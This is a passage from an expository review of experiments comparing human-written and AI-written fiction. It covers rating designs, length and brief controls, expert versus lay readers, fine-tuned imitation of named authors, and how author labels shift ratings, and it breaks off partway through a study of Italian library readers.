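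A Latin square avoids the repetition. It is a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and every column. *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (2023), a study of people correcting scanned text, explains that the arrangement controls two sources of variation at once. With stories, the rows can be raters, the columns briefs, and the cells the source of the story that the rater reads:

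| | Brief 1 | Brief 2 | Brief 3 | Brief 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Human | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| Rater B | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Human |
| Rater C | Model Y | Model Z | Human | Model X |
| Rater D | Model Z | Human | Model X | Model Y |

Each rater reads one story from every source and never sees the same brief twice, and every source covers every brief. A lenient rater or an inspiring brief therefore adds the same amount to every source's average. The drawbacks are that no rater can compare two stories written from the same brief, and each story is read only once unless more raters repeat the grid. *EMTeC* (2024), which tracked people's eye movements as they read machine-generated texts, used a larger version of this design, with 42 items and 14 combinations of model and settings. Its 14 reading lists ensured that each participant saw every item once and every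 combination three times.

*Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with pairwise comparison. It tested a system in which several copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, divide up the planning and writing of a story. The study compared six versions of this system with human stories and with two simpler systems, in which the model wrote the story in one go. The raters were writers or had a degree in a subject such as literature. They read two stories on the same brief and chose the better one on plot, creativity, development of characters and setting, and language use, and then overall. They could also rate the two about the same. The assignment followed a Latin square, so no rater judged the same brief more than once, and raters judged no more than five pairs in a sitting.

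Huot and colleagues collected 9,900 judgments. That number fits 55 briefs, 36 possible pairings of the nine sources and five questions, in which case raters read 1,980 pairs, 440 of them with a human story on one side. To turn the choices into a ranking, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength *s* such that:

chance that source *i* beats source *j* = *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

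A source with a strength of 3 would beat a source with a strength of 1 in 75% of pairs. The human stories were strongest overall and on all four criteria, though their lead was smallest on language use. Among the machine-written stories, raters preferred those in which separate agents wrote the opening, the climax and the other parts. The raters' agreement was close to that in the two 2023 studies, with a kappa of 0.46.

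### Length checks

Length could decide a comparison like this by itself, because readers may think longer stories are richer. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams set no length limit for the models, whose stories averaged 379 words and ranged from 23 to 1,223. They suggested 250 to 1,200 words to the students. This controlled length only loosely, but neither the students nor the models had to cut or pad their stories.

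*New Yorker* stories run from 1,000 to 2,400 words, and the models' first attempts were usually 20% to 50% shorter than requested. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had each model lengthen its story, in up to 20 rewrites, until it came within 200 words of the original. This ruled out length as an explanation for differences in the ratings, but it may have made the models' stories worse. Stretching a finished story probably leads to repetition, and two of the experts complained that the AI stories fell into repetitive patterns or suddenly rushed through time after the first scene. The experts rated only the expanded versions, so we don't know how the first drafts would have done.

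Huot and colleagues did not control story length, but checked afterwards whether it had affected raters' choices. Human stories averaged 1,439 words, stories Gemini wrote in one go about 1,200, and stories written in parts by separate agents more than 3,000. Excluding ties, raters chose the longer story in about 51% of pairs overall, so they showed no general preference for longer stories.

The check is coarse because the figure pools all the pairs. On average, the human stories were longer than those of four rival systems and shorter than those of the other four. Raters who preferred the human stories would have chosen the longer text in about half of those pairs, whatever they thought about length. Raters who liked stories of about 1,400 words and disliked anything much shorter or longer would also have produced a figure near 50%. A stricter check would use only pairs with a human story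 and compare how often it won against shorter and longer rivals. Still, the human stories beat rivals twice their length, so any explanation based on length would have to be complicated.

### Unequal briefs

Among the three older studies, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams came closest to an identical brief, in which both sides start with the same information and freedom. The students and the models worked from the same sentence, but the students could research Toole and revise, while each model answered once from a fresh start. Bing Chat's content filter also deleted most of its stories before it finished them, so the researchers needed more than 100 attempts to get five.

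*Art or Artifice?* used human stories that *The New Yorker* had chosen to publish, written without an outline from the researchers. GPT-4 later summarized each story in a single sentence, in some cases two or three years after publication. A person checked the sentence, and the models wrote stories of about 1,400 words from it.

That one-sentence summary could lose much of what made the original story good. GPT-4's summary of "Listening for the Click", for example, describes a journey of "introspection, betrayal, love, and personal growth". A model that follows it will write about personal growth, and an expert will then ask whether the story avoids clichés. Another story, about repairs to a leaking university building, could be very funny, but nothing in its summary shows this, and it ends with the tenants resigned and hoping for better times.

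The team gave the models professional writers' plots because earlier research had found that models are poor at inventing their own. This helps the models and lets experts judge the telling separately from the idea. The models may also have seen some of the 12 stories in training, since all of them were online. But the original writers presumably chose plots they knew how to use, while the models had no choice. Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) object in *Pron vs Prompt* that expanding a summary is "only a part of the creative writing process".

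For the *Agents' Room* comparison, Huot and colleagues ran workshops for 28 writers, who made up their own prompts, such as one about a ghost who gives business advice to a food truck owner. Each writer drafted a story, revised it after comments from other participants, and submitted it to a workshop leader, who could ask for further changes. A workshop lasted three to four weeks. The models received the finished prompts but no comments.

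Writers who set their own prompts have a real advantage. They can choose subjects that suit them and leave out of the prompt whatever they are saving for the story, which helps because the creativity criterion covered whether a story included original elements that the prompt did not mention. Huot and colleagues wanted good stories for training and testing their system, so equal conditions for people and models were not their main aim. Readers preferred the workshopped fiction to the stories Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote from the prompts, but the study didn't test how the same writers would have done with a stranger's prompt and one draft.

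Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, used a different method to give the writers and the model the same start. They used the first half of 25 passages of contemporary Japanese fiction by professional and amateur writers, each half 300 to 500 syllables long, as shared openings. Each opening had four possible endings: the author's own, one ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one ChatGPT-4 wrote with detailed instructions, and one the author and ChatGPT-4 wrote together. In the summer of 2024, 58 readers, mostly with backgrounds in creative writing or Japanese literature, ranked the four endings to every opening without knowing which was which.

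The researchers gave 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, then added up the points each reader gave each kind of ending over the 25 stories. If readers ranked the endings at random, each kind would average 137.5 points per reader.

| Ending | Average total per reader |
|---|---|
| Author working with ChatGPT-4 | 145.0 |
| Author's original | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
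| ChatGPT-4 with the opening only | 130.7 |

The only clear difference was between the collaborative endings and those that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone. The authors' endings scored about a third of a point higher per story than those ChatGPT-4 endings, on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers disagreed most about the authors' endings, which received some of the highest totals and some of the lowest, while the collaborative endings rarely scored very high or very low.

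Ranking gives every reader exactly 22 points to distribute for each story, so no reader can be more lenient overall than another. Asano and Bastos report that readers did not differ systematically in how they scored, but for overall leniency the scoring method guarantees that result.

Unlike an outline, a shared opening sets the voice and style as well as the situation, and nobody has to condense a finished story into a sentence. But it gives the two sides different tasks. The author wrote the opening knowing, or at least suspecting, where it would lead, while ChatGPT-4 had to continue in someone else's voice. The author's "ending", however, was only the next part of a longer work, and some of these excerpts seemed to skip important events. Asano and Bastos think this may explain why some readers found the only fully human version the least coherent. Authors who wrote a proper ending to their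 own opening might have done better.

*Pron vs Prompt* describes the most equal of these contests. The Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, who has won major Spanish-language prizes, and GPT-4 Turbo each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films. Each then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles. The titles affected the scores. GPT-4's scores for originality of style were 57% higher on Pron's titles than on its own, while Pron did slightly better on several criteria with GPT-4's titles. He explained that he hadn't liked those titles and had tried to take them in a completely different direction.

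### The choice of human baseline

These five comparisons show why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats the choice of human comparator as a "first-order methodological question".

| Human writers | Models | What each side started from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five student volunteers | GPT-4 and 11 others, 2023 | The same prompt | GPT-4 about 10 points ahead out of 100, but not significantly so on totals |
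| Twelve *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, 2023 | Free choice for the authors, one-sentence plots for the models | Authors passed 85% of tests, the best model 30% |
| 28 workshop writers | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | The writers' own prompts, with feedback and revision for the writers | Human stories ranked first |
| Professional and amateur Japanese novelists | ChatGPT-4, 2024 | Openings by the human authors | No reliable difference between the authors' endings and the models' |
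| One prize-winning novelist | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | The same 60 titles | Novelist scored about twice as high on creativity |

The two 2023 studies therefore conflict: GPT-4 did slightly better than human writers in Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's study and far worse in *Art or Artifice?*. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think the main causes are that the human writers in *Art or Artifice?* were highly successful and wrote without constraints. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with these two studies, which also used different rubrics, different numbers of prompts and stories of very different lengths. In the later contest, Pron, a top writer, and GPT-4 Turbo worked to the same brief, and GPT-4 Turbo still lost heavily when six literary experts judged the texts. So the writer's standing probably accounts for a good part of the gap by itself, at least for models of that period.

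The claim that a model writes "better than humans" can therefore be modest or very large, depending on which humans it is compared with. Marco and colleagues describe their earlier work in which they fine-tuned BART, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4, to write film synopses. Casual readers found its synopses more attractive than those of average writers. Beating creative-writing students means more, but the five students were unpaid and wrote one odd story each. Failing to beat Pron shows only that GPT-4 Turbo was not among the best writers in the world, a standard that almost no human writer meets.

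Published stories have a further advantage, because *The New Yorker* chose them from everything its authors and many others had submitted. Each model produced one story per plot, at its default settings, and that story went to the experts without any selection. A closer match would have been for an editor to choose the best of many model drafts, or for the writers to produce something new to order, as Pron did 60 times. Selection might also have helped GPT-4 in the contest with Pron. Experts gave 11 of its synopses the highest mark for creativity, though no synopsis received that mark twice.

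Using several baselines in one study would make the scores much easier to interpret. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs but decided against it, for good reasons. They would have had to recruit 12 more writers and pay experts to judge their stories. They also found it hard to define an amateur, and feared that writers from online job platforms would use a language model, as an estimated 33% to 46% of workers there already did. But without amateurs it's hard to know what a pass rate of 30% means, since an ordinary person writing from the same one-sentence plot might have done no better. The experts gave a small hint of how the models compare with amateurs when they guessed, at the end of the study, whether each story was by an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI. They attributed Claude's stories to an amateur more often than to an AI, but attributed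 more than 80% of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to an AI.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's style study kept the same human texts while changing the model, which shows more clearly what has improved. Expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI text in 62% of cases after fine-tuning.

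## Experts and ordinary readers judging the same pairs

The judges behind that reversal had all trained as writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also showed the same pairs of excerpts to readers without such training, and the two groups disagreed sharply about the prompted models. In their companion paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated the test of untrained readers with about four times as many people. Another team found an even wider split over five-sentence stories. Experts preferred the stories by people, while non-experts preferred those by models.

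### How the style study worked

Five doctoral students in English literature helped Chakrabarty and Dhillon choose the 50 authors, who include Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Sally Rooney, and described each one's style. The 28 writers picked the authors they wanted to imitate. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts of 200 to 450 words. The three prompted models wrote another 150 from the same briefs. The researchers paired every human excerpt with an AI excerpt about the same scene, and each model appeared in 50 pairs.

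For the fine-tuned condition, they cut the 30 living authors' books into passages of 250 to 650 words, and GPT-4o described the events in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the passages from the descriptions, a method called instruction back-translation. Each model was therefore tested on the same task it had been trained to do with that author's books. On average, the training text was 583 times as long as the prompt for the unmodified models. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

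The 28 writers then served as the expert judges. The lay judges were 131 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. All were college-educated, came from the United States or Britain, and had a perfect record on the site. Three experts and five lay judges saw each pair, and the majority decided. Experts earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality and $100 for judging ten on style, which also required reading the author's real passage.

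The study compares the models' writing with other people's imitations of Moshfegh or Murakami. Neither was compared with the real passage, so nobody knows how either would have done against it.

### What each group chose

Experts preferred the human text over text from prompted models in 82.7% of pairs for quality and 72.0% for style. Lay judges preferred the human text in 44.0% of the same pairs for quality and 52.7% for style. After fine-tuning, the two groups' preferences nearly converged. Experts chose the AI text in 62.2% of pairs for quality and 81.1% for style, and lay judges chose it in 68.9% and 80.0%.

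Lay judges clearly preferred the AI text on both style and quality only after the models were fine-tuned. With prompted models, they slightly preferred the human text on style. On quality, they chose the human text in 66 of 150 pairs (44.0%), and the 95% interval of about 36% to 52% includes an even split. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's statement that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing" is therefore too strong for the prompted models.

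The companion paper has stronger evidence on lay readers because it includes 516 of them, with 19 judging each prompted pair and 21 judging each fine-tuned pair. Its expert judgments are apparently the same as in the other paper, since the 28 judges, the number of pairs and the kappa values all match. Chakrabarty and colleagues also analyse individual choices instead of majorities. For the quality of prompted AI text, they report an odds ratio of 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among lay readers.

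Each ratio divides the AI excerpts' odds of winning by the human excerpts', and because readers had to pick one of the two, it equals the square of the AI excerpts' plain odds. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI text, then:

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

For lay readers, the square root of 1.82 is about 1.35, so the AI share is 1.35 / 2.35, or 57%. For experts, the square root of 0.13 is about 0.36, so the AI share is 0.36 / 1.36, or roughly 27%. Experts therefore chose the human excerpts about 2.7 times as often as the AI ones, although the paper's phrase "six- to eight-fold preferences" sounds as if they did so up to eight times as often.

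The share of individual choices that went to each model's text was:

| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, lay readers | Style, experts | Style, lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Individual experts picked the human text about 73% of the time in the prompted pairs, and majority voting raised that to nearly 83%. With 131 lay judges, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but with 516, lay readers favoured the fine-tuned text by a significantly wider margin than experts did on both questions.

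### Prompting and fine-tuning

The experts' reversal rests on figures that aren't directly comparable, because the prompted figure covers three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned one covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o alone. Its share of the experts' quality choices rose from 19% when prompted to 58% when fine-tuned. Its share among lay readers rose much less, from 62% to 70%, because they already liked the prompted version.

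Grouping all prompted models together is also misleading. The experts chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's excerpts for quality 43% of the time, with an interval of 33% to 54%, so they may have had no real preference between its excerpts and the writers'. They clearly preferred the writers' excerpts to those from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a 2024 model could already come close to MFA writers from a prompt alone, the experts' verdict on prompting is probably the most outdated result. The 54% for AI text in *The New York Times* quiz of March 2026 is close to the lay readers' 57% in the style study, but the quiz was open to anyone, so it provides little evidence about experts.

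One brief asked for a scene in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, in which a man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to family, friends and colleagues and gets a disappointingly mild response. Three experts compared one writer's version with prompted GPT-4o's, and all three chose the writer's. Two objected to GPT-4o's comparison of the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, two objected to its comparison of subject lines to tarot cards, and one praised the human version for its restraint. Three experts also compared the same human version with the fine-tuned model's, which was crude, funny and full of internet slang. All three chose the fine-tuned model's version, and one called the human version "very distant and expository".

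The human text hadn't changed, but a style that had seemed restrained beside an overwritten rival seemed flat beside a livelier one.

Fine-tuning helped more with some authors than with others. Across both groups of readers, the model won between 18% (Tulathimutte) and 98% (Roxane Gay) of the style choices. For quality, it won more than half the choices for 28 of the 30 authors, but lay readers cast 63 of every 72 votes in that count, so the result mostly reflects their preferences. The amount of training text made no detectable difference. The researchers had two books by Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but across all 30 authors the size of the collection explained less than 2% of the variation in the model's success.

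Fine-tuning sometimes produces ungrammatical sentences, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also had GPT-4o fix errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts. On rare occasions they regenerated an excerpt because it had missed part of the brief or copied the original passage. These steps are sensible for finding out what such a system can produce, but the papers describe no similar editing for the writers. Copy-editing might have helped them too, since some of their excerpts contain slips that readers could have held against them.

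### How far the readers agreed

Experts agreed with each other more than lay readers did about the quality of prompted text, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08. Two lay readers given the same pair chose the same excerpt roughly 54% of the time, barely above chance, while two experts did so at least 70% of the time. Lay agreement on style was also low for the prompted models, with a kappa of 0.10, and rose to 0.26 after fine-tuning.

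Lay readers gave 57% of their quality choices to the prompted models and 70% to the fine-tuned ones, so they can't all have been guessing, which would have produced an even split. But when each reader sees a pair only once, inconsistent choices look the same as an unusual but steady taste. Showing readers some of the same pairs again a week later would help to tell the two apart, but neither paper describes such a check.

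Agreement also determines how many readers a study needs. A standard formula estimates how closely a second panel of the same size would reproduce a panel's results, from one pair of texts to the next. With *k* readers and an agreement of *r* between any two of them:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With kappa as a reasonable approximation of *r*, three experts reach 0.68, 19 lay readers 0.62, and five lay readers only 0.30. The five lay judges per pair in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study were therefore too few to show which particular excerpts lay readers liked. The larger panels in the companion paper were nearly as dependable as the three experts but still disagreed with them about the prompted models, so the disagreement is not just noise from careless readers.

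After fine-tuning, the experts' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, and two experts would have chosen the same excerpt about 84% of the time. They mostly agreed within each pair, but favoured the AI text in some pairs and the human text in others. Overall, they preferred the AI text 58% of the time, and a different set of excerpts could have changed that figure.

The study had only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each used in three pairs. Experts preferred the AI text in 56 of the 90 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 52% to 72% if the pairs were independent. The interval is wider if an excerpt that wins one pair is more likely to win its other two. With the same correction as for the Mathemyths stories, and the same invented value of 0.2 for similarity within groups, the 90 pairs are equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and the interval becomes 50% to 74%. The researchers had planned an analysis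 that treated both readers and briefs as samples, but it often failed to run properly, so they switched to one that allows only for differences between readers. They report that the planned analysis gave similar estimates when it worked.

The experts may have been close to evenly divided between the fine-tuned models and the writers on quality. But on style they chose the AI text in 81% of pairs, and no plausible correction would bring that near an even split.

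### Five-sentence stories

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) uses a psychology task that tests ordinary people's creativity. Participants get three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and write a story of at most five sentences that includes them. The instructions rule out the obvious plot, which in this example would be stamping a letter and sending it. Sixty people from Prolific, all living in Britain and fluent in English, and sixty language models each wrote a story for each of four sets of words, following identical instructions. The team removed one participant who hadn't followed the instructions, along with stories that were much too short or long, which left 431 stories.

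Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated all the stories without knowing which were written by people. The non-experts were another 96 people from Prolific, and each of 273 stories received ratings from five of them. Both groups used a five-point scale.

| Quality rated | Experts, human stories | Experts, AI stories | Non-experts, human stories | Non-experts, AI stories |
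|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

Experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher for creativity, while non-experts rated the AI stories 1.2 points higher. Scores on the four qualities were correlated in both groups, especially among the experts, so the four rows are closer to one overall judgment than to four separate findings.

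Experts and lay readers disagreed more here than in the style study, where lay readers only leaned towards the prompted models. The human writers were amateurs, which probably explains some of the lay readers' enthusiasm for the AI stories. It also makes the experts' preference for the human stories more surprising, since Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts were comparing the models with trained writers.

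The stories also differed in length. They were limited to five sentences, but the sentences could be any length, and the models used more words. Non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with more different words, while experts' ratings depended mainly on how much a story's meaning differed from that of others written from the same three words. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complicated language may create an illusion of creativity for untrained readers.

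The experts may have marked the AI stories down partly because they had read so many of them. The two experts read all 431 stories, about half of them by models, while each non-expert read about 14. A story about a magical letter in a bustling city may seem inventive at first, but tiresome to someone who has read a dozen like it that week. Non-experts who read all 431 stories might also have marked the AI stories down. The researchers could have separated the effects of training and exposure by giving a few non-experts the whole set.

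Two experts are also very few. They agreed well with each other, but two people with similar backgrounds may simply share a taste, and a third could have disagreed with both. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that two trained raters is the recommended minimum, and that professional writers might have made the ratings more reliable. (The experts were also much better than the non-experts at guessing which stories were by models, which may have affected their ratings.)

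### Trained perception or the taste of a guild

There are two main explanations for why experts and lay readers disagree. One is that training in writing helps people see faults that others miss. The other is that experts have learned the preferences of a small profession, and agree with each other only because they had similar training.

The written reasons partly support the first explanation. Lay judges tended to praise text that flowed well or was easy to follow, and described its emotional effect in general terms such as "moving" or "powerful". Experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79), quoted particular lines more often and explained their effect. In one pair of passages imitating the French memoirist Annie Ernaux, a girl eats with her father in a smart restaurant. Two experts independently complained that the weaker version kept explaining the narrator's discomfort with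 wealth. Both preferred the other version's plain remark that in those days the narrator didn't know what yoghurt was.

One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. An expert admired the voice of the fine-tuned Tulathimutte excerpt, while a lay reader had to reread it and chose the other version for being clear and simple. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how many reasons of each type they found, so the examples suggest a pattern but don't show how common it is.

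The style question provides better evidence because personal taste should matter less. Readers saw the author's real passage and only had to choose the closer imitation. With prompted models, experts chose the human version about 71% of the time and lay readers about half the time. A liking for the house style of writing programmes wouldn't obviously make someone better at judging resemblance, although wide reading might. Lay readers could also spot a close imitation when the difference was large, choosing the fine-tuned models' version 80% of the time. However, readers didn't judge style entirely separately from quality, as the two judgments correlated at 0.64 among experts and 0.52 among lay readers for prompted text.

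Chakrabarty and colleagues also counted the clichés in every excerpt. Another model listed them, and two of the researchers removed the false alarms. They also scored each excerpt with Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be by AI. Prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores did worse with the experts, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. So the experts were responding partly to something measurable, but clichés explain only a small part of what they disliked.

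Some of the writers' comments support the guild explanation. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA students arrive having read the same books and that the programmes push them towards a particular way of writing. Another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness the programmes produce. The experts' reasons, such as a dislike of exposition and of narrators who spell out what a scene means, also sound like workshop advice. Many successful popular novels explain a great deal, and their readers don't seem to mind.

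The reversal after fine-tuning fits both explanations. Fine-tuning may have removed real faults that the experts had noticed, or it may have taught GPT-4o their profession's taste, because the researchers trained it on the critically admired authors whom the profession holds up as models. Including expert judges with different training, such as editors of romance or crime fiction, could have separated the explanations. If they had also rejected the prompted excerpts, a shared MFA taste would be a less likely cause. Ismayilzada's study provides limited evidence of this kind, because its two psychology students preferred the human stories without having attended an American writing programme, though exposure could also explain their ratings.

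Neither explanation means that lay readers are wrong about what they enjoy. Someone choosing a novel for a train journey may reasonably want clear sentences, and the judgments of 516 general readers are a better guide to that choice than those of 28 writers. Experts sometimes use the same standard. One of the writers, after learning that they had chosen AI text, admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about choosing the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. Lay preferences are a poor guide, though, to whether a model could write something a literary magazine would publish.

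### When the judges are also the writers

All 28 expert judges had also competed in the contest, so the same people wrote the human excerpts and judged them. If this group overvalues some habit, such as ending a scene on an unexplained image, the habit would appear in the human excerpts and win votes, inflating the human share in the prompted condition. Shared taste can't easily explain the fine-tuned condition, where the judges voted against their colleagues' excerpts, and if anything it makes that result more convincing.

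Judges may also have compared responses to a brief they had worked on themselves, since the papers exclude only a writer's own excerpts. Someone who has spent hours on the September 11 scene in Moshfegh's style knows where it is difficult and may be a better judge of how others handled it, but may also favour the version that solved the problem as they did. The 28 were also unusual in being willing to take part. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that other writers refused because the researchers work on AI, and acknowledge that nearly all their recruits came from American programmes. Judges from outside the group, such as the literary agents in *Art or Artifice?*, would have made the expert result easier to generalise.

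### Imitation as a test of writing

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid MFA writers to imitate famous authors. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, a paper on a story-writing app they developed with writers at Google DeepMind, say that writers arguably find style imitation contrived because they mainly want to find their own voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend the task on the grounds that teachers of rhetoric have used imitation for centuries, many young writers copy authors they admire, and their recruits could choose whom to imitate. But they accept that MFA writers may not be very good at imitation, and that paying them may not have brought out their best work. One writer said in an interview that it had felt partly like labour done for a fee.

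The task suits a fine-tuned model unusually well because it has a fixed target and plenty of examples. The tight brief does not test invention, and the excerpt is too short for much plot or character development.

Another difficulty with the quality question is that readers saw only the two excerpts, not the author's passage. A faithful imitation of a difficult stylist can then look like bad writing, as the complaint about Wallace's sentences shows, and a writer who smooths out the oddities may win on quality but lose on style. Across the 30 authors, models that did well on one question didn't always do well on the other. The model for Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of the style choices but 49% of the quality choices.

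## What knowing or guessing the author does to ratings

The comparisons so far depend on raters not knowing whether a person or a model wrote each text. But researchers use the word "blind" for several designs that measure different things.

| Design | What raters know about the author | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No author label | Nothing, and often not even that AI is involved | Which text raters prefer, provided they don't work out the source |
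| A label that may be false | A statement that a person or a model wrote the text, which is untrue for some raters | How far a belief about the author changes the rating of the same text |
| No label, then a source guess | Nothing, until the researchers ask who wrote the text | Whether raters can tell, and so whether the blinding worked |

Researchers use false author labels to test how a belief about the author affects ratings. Raters who see such a label aren't blinded, because it gives them a definite belief about who wrote the text.

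### Labels that may be false

Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, recruited 1,682 adults online and had each read one of six short stories. People had written three and ChatGPT the other three, on comparable themes. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

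The ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher than the human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings rose by about another 3% when readers believed a person was the author. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* notes that readers with a favourable view of AI rated stories labelled as AI-written higher than sceptics did. The 3% is therefore an average over readers who reacted differently.

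The evidence is stronger for the label effect than for ChatGPT having written better stories. Each story appeared under both labels, so a dull opening or weak plot affected the ratings under both labels equally. But ChatGPT's lead rests on only three stories against three. Even if all three ChatGPT stories had outscored all three human ones, randomly dividing the six stories into two groups of three would produce that result 1 time in 20, or 1 in 10 if we also count the reverse result. So the experiment is good evidence that readers liked these three ChatGPT stories better than these three human ones, but weak evidence about ChatGPT and human writers in general.

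Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave each of 380 readers one story from a pool of 100 written by people and 100 written by AI. With only about two readers per story, the ratings can't show which individual stories are good, but 200 stories represent human and AI writing much better than a few would.

Readers don't always prefer the AI stories under this design. In a 2024 study that Chu and Liu described in the magazine Down To Earth, more than 2,000 people read stories, half of them with an AI label, and found the human-written ones more absorbing. The AI stories had longer sentences and paragraphs, and the human writers varied their style more. The conflict with Sears and Weisberg's results could come from differences in the models, prompts or stories.

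The label effect is much more consistent. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and co-authors had people evaluate writing by ChatGPT, and those who believed that AI was involved found the same text less authentic and enjoyed it less. The team tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but Berg says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

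The effect is consistent but not necessarily large. The 16 experiments averaged about 1,700 people each. An experiment of that size comparing two equal groups will usually detect a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. The 3% effect in Sears and Weisberg's experiment is also small, and is about half the difference between their ChatGPT and human stories.

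The experiment also had no group of readers without a label, so the 3% could be a penalty for AI, a bonus for people, or some of each. That makes the figure hard to apply to an unlabelled test, where readers probably assume by default that a short story has a human author.

Abel and Johnson tested whether the author label on a story affects what readers do as well as how they rate it. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown and showed the first half to a nationally representative sample of 654 people. Half of the people knew that GPT-4 wrote it, and the other half believed Brown did. Those who knew rated the story lower but were willing to pay just as much to read the rest.

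With about 327 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in payment is about 0.15 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could have missed a small drop but not a large one. One explanation is that rating is free, so readers can use it to express an opinion about AI, while paying makes them ask whether they want to know how the story ends. Brown wrote none of the stories, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have paid more for one he had written.

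*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* measures how truthfully labelling the author affects the empathy people feel for stories by other people and by ChatGPT. The researchers were interested in chatbots for mental health and social support. Some of the ChatGPT stories came from a ready-made collection, and ChatGPT wrote the others in response to the participant's own story.

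| ChatGPT's story | Author hidden: human | Author hidden: ChatGPT | Author disclosed: human | Author disclosed: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a collection | 4.01 | 3.83 | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| In response to the participant's story | 3.96 | 4.30 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Disclosure moved the comparison against ChatGPT by 0.31 points in the top row and 0.25 in the bottom row. The shift was about the same size in both, but it changed the conclusion in different ways. In the top row a small human lead became a large one, and in the bottom row ChatGPT's clear lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. (At least in the top row, the hidden and disclosed versions had different numbers of participants, so some of the shift may come from who took part.)

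A label may also change the criteria evaluators use, not just raise or lower their scores. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the supposed author. For example, an evaluator might call a plain sentence restrained if they think a novelist wrote it, but bland if they think a chatbot did. If so, the size of the label effect will depend on the text, and an estimate from one set of stories may not apply to another.

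### Stories with no label

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, ran a small test without author labels at the public library in Mortara, in northern Italy. Twenty volunteers read three stories in random order, with geometric shapes in place of the titles. Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian novelists of the twentieth century, wrote one, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two. Farrell didn't mention AI to the volunteers until the end, and excluded two who didn't rate all three stories.

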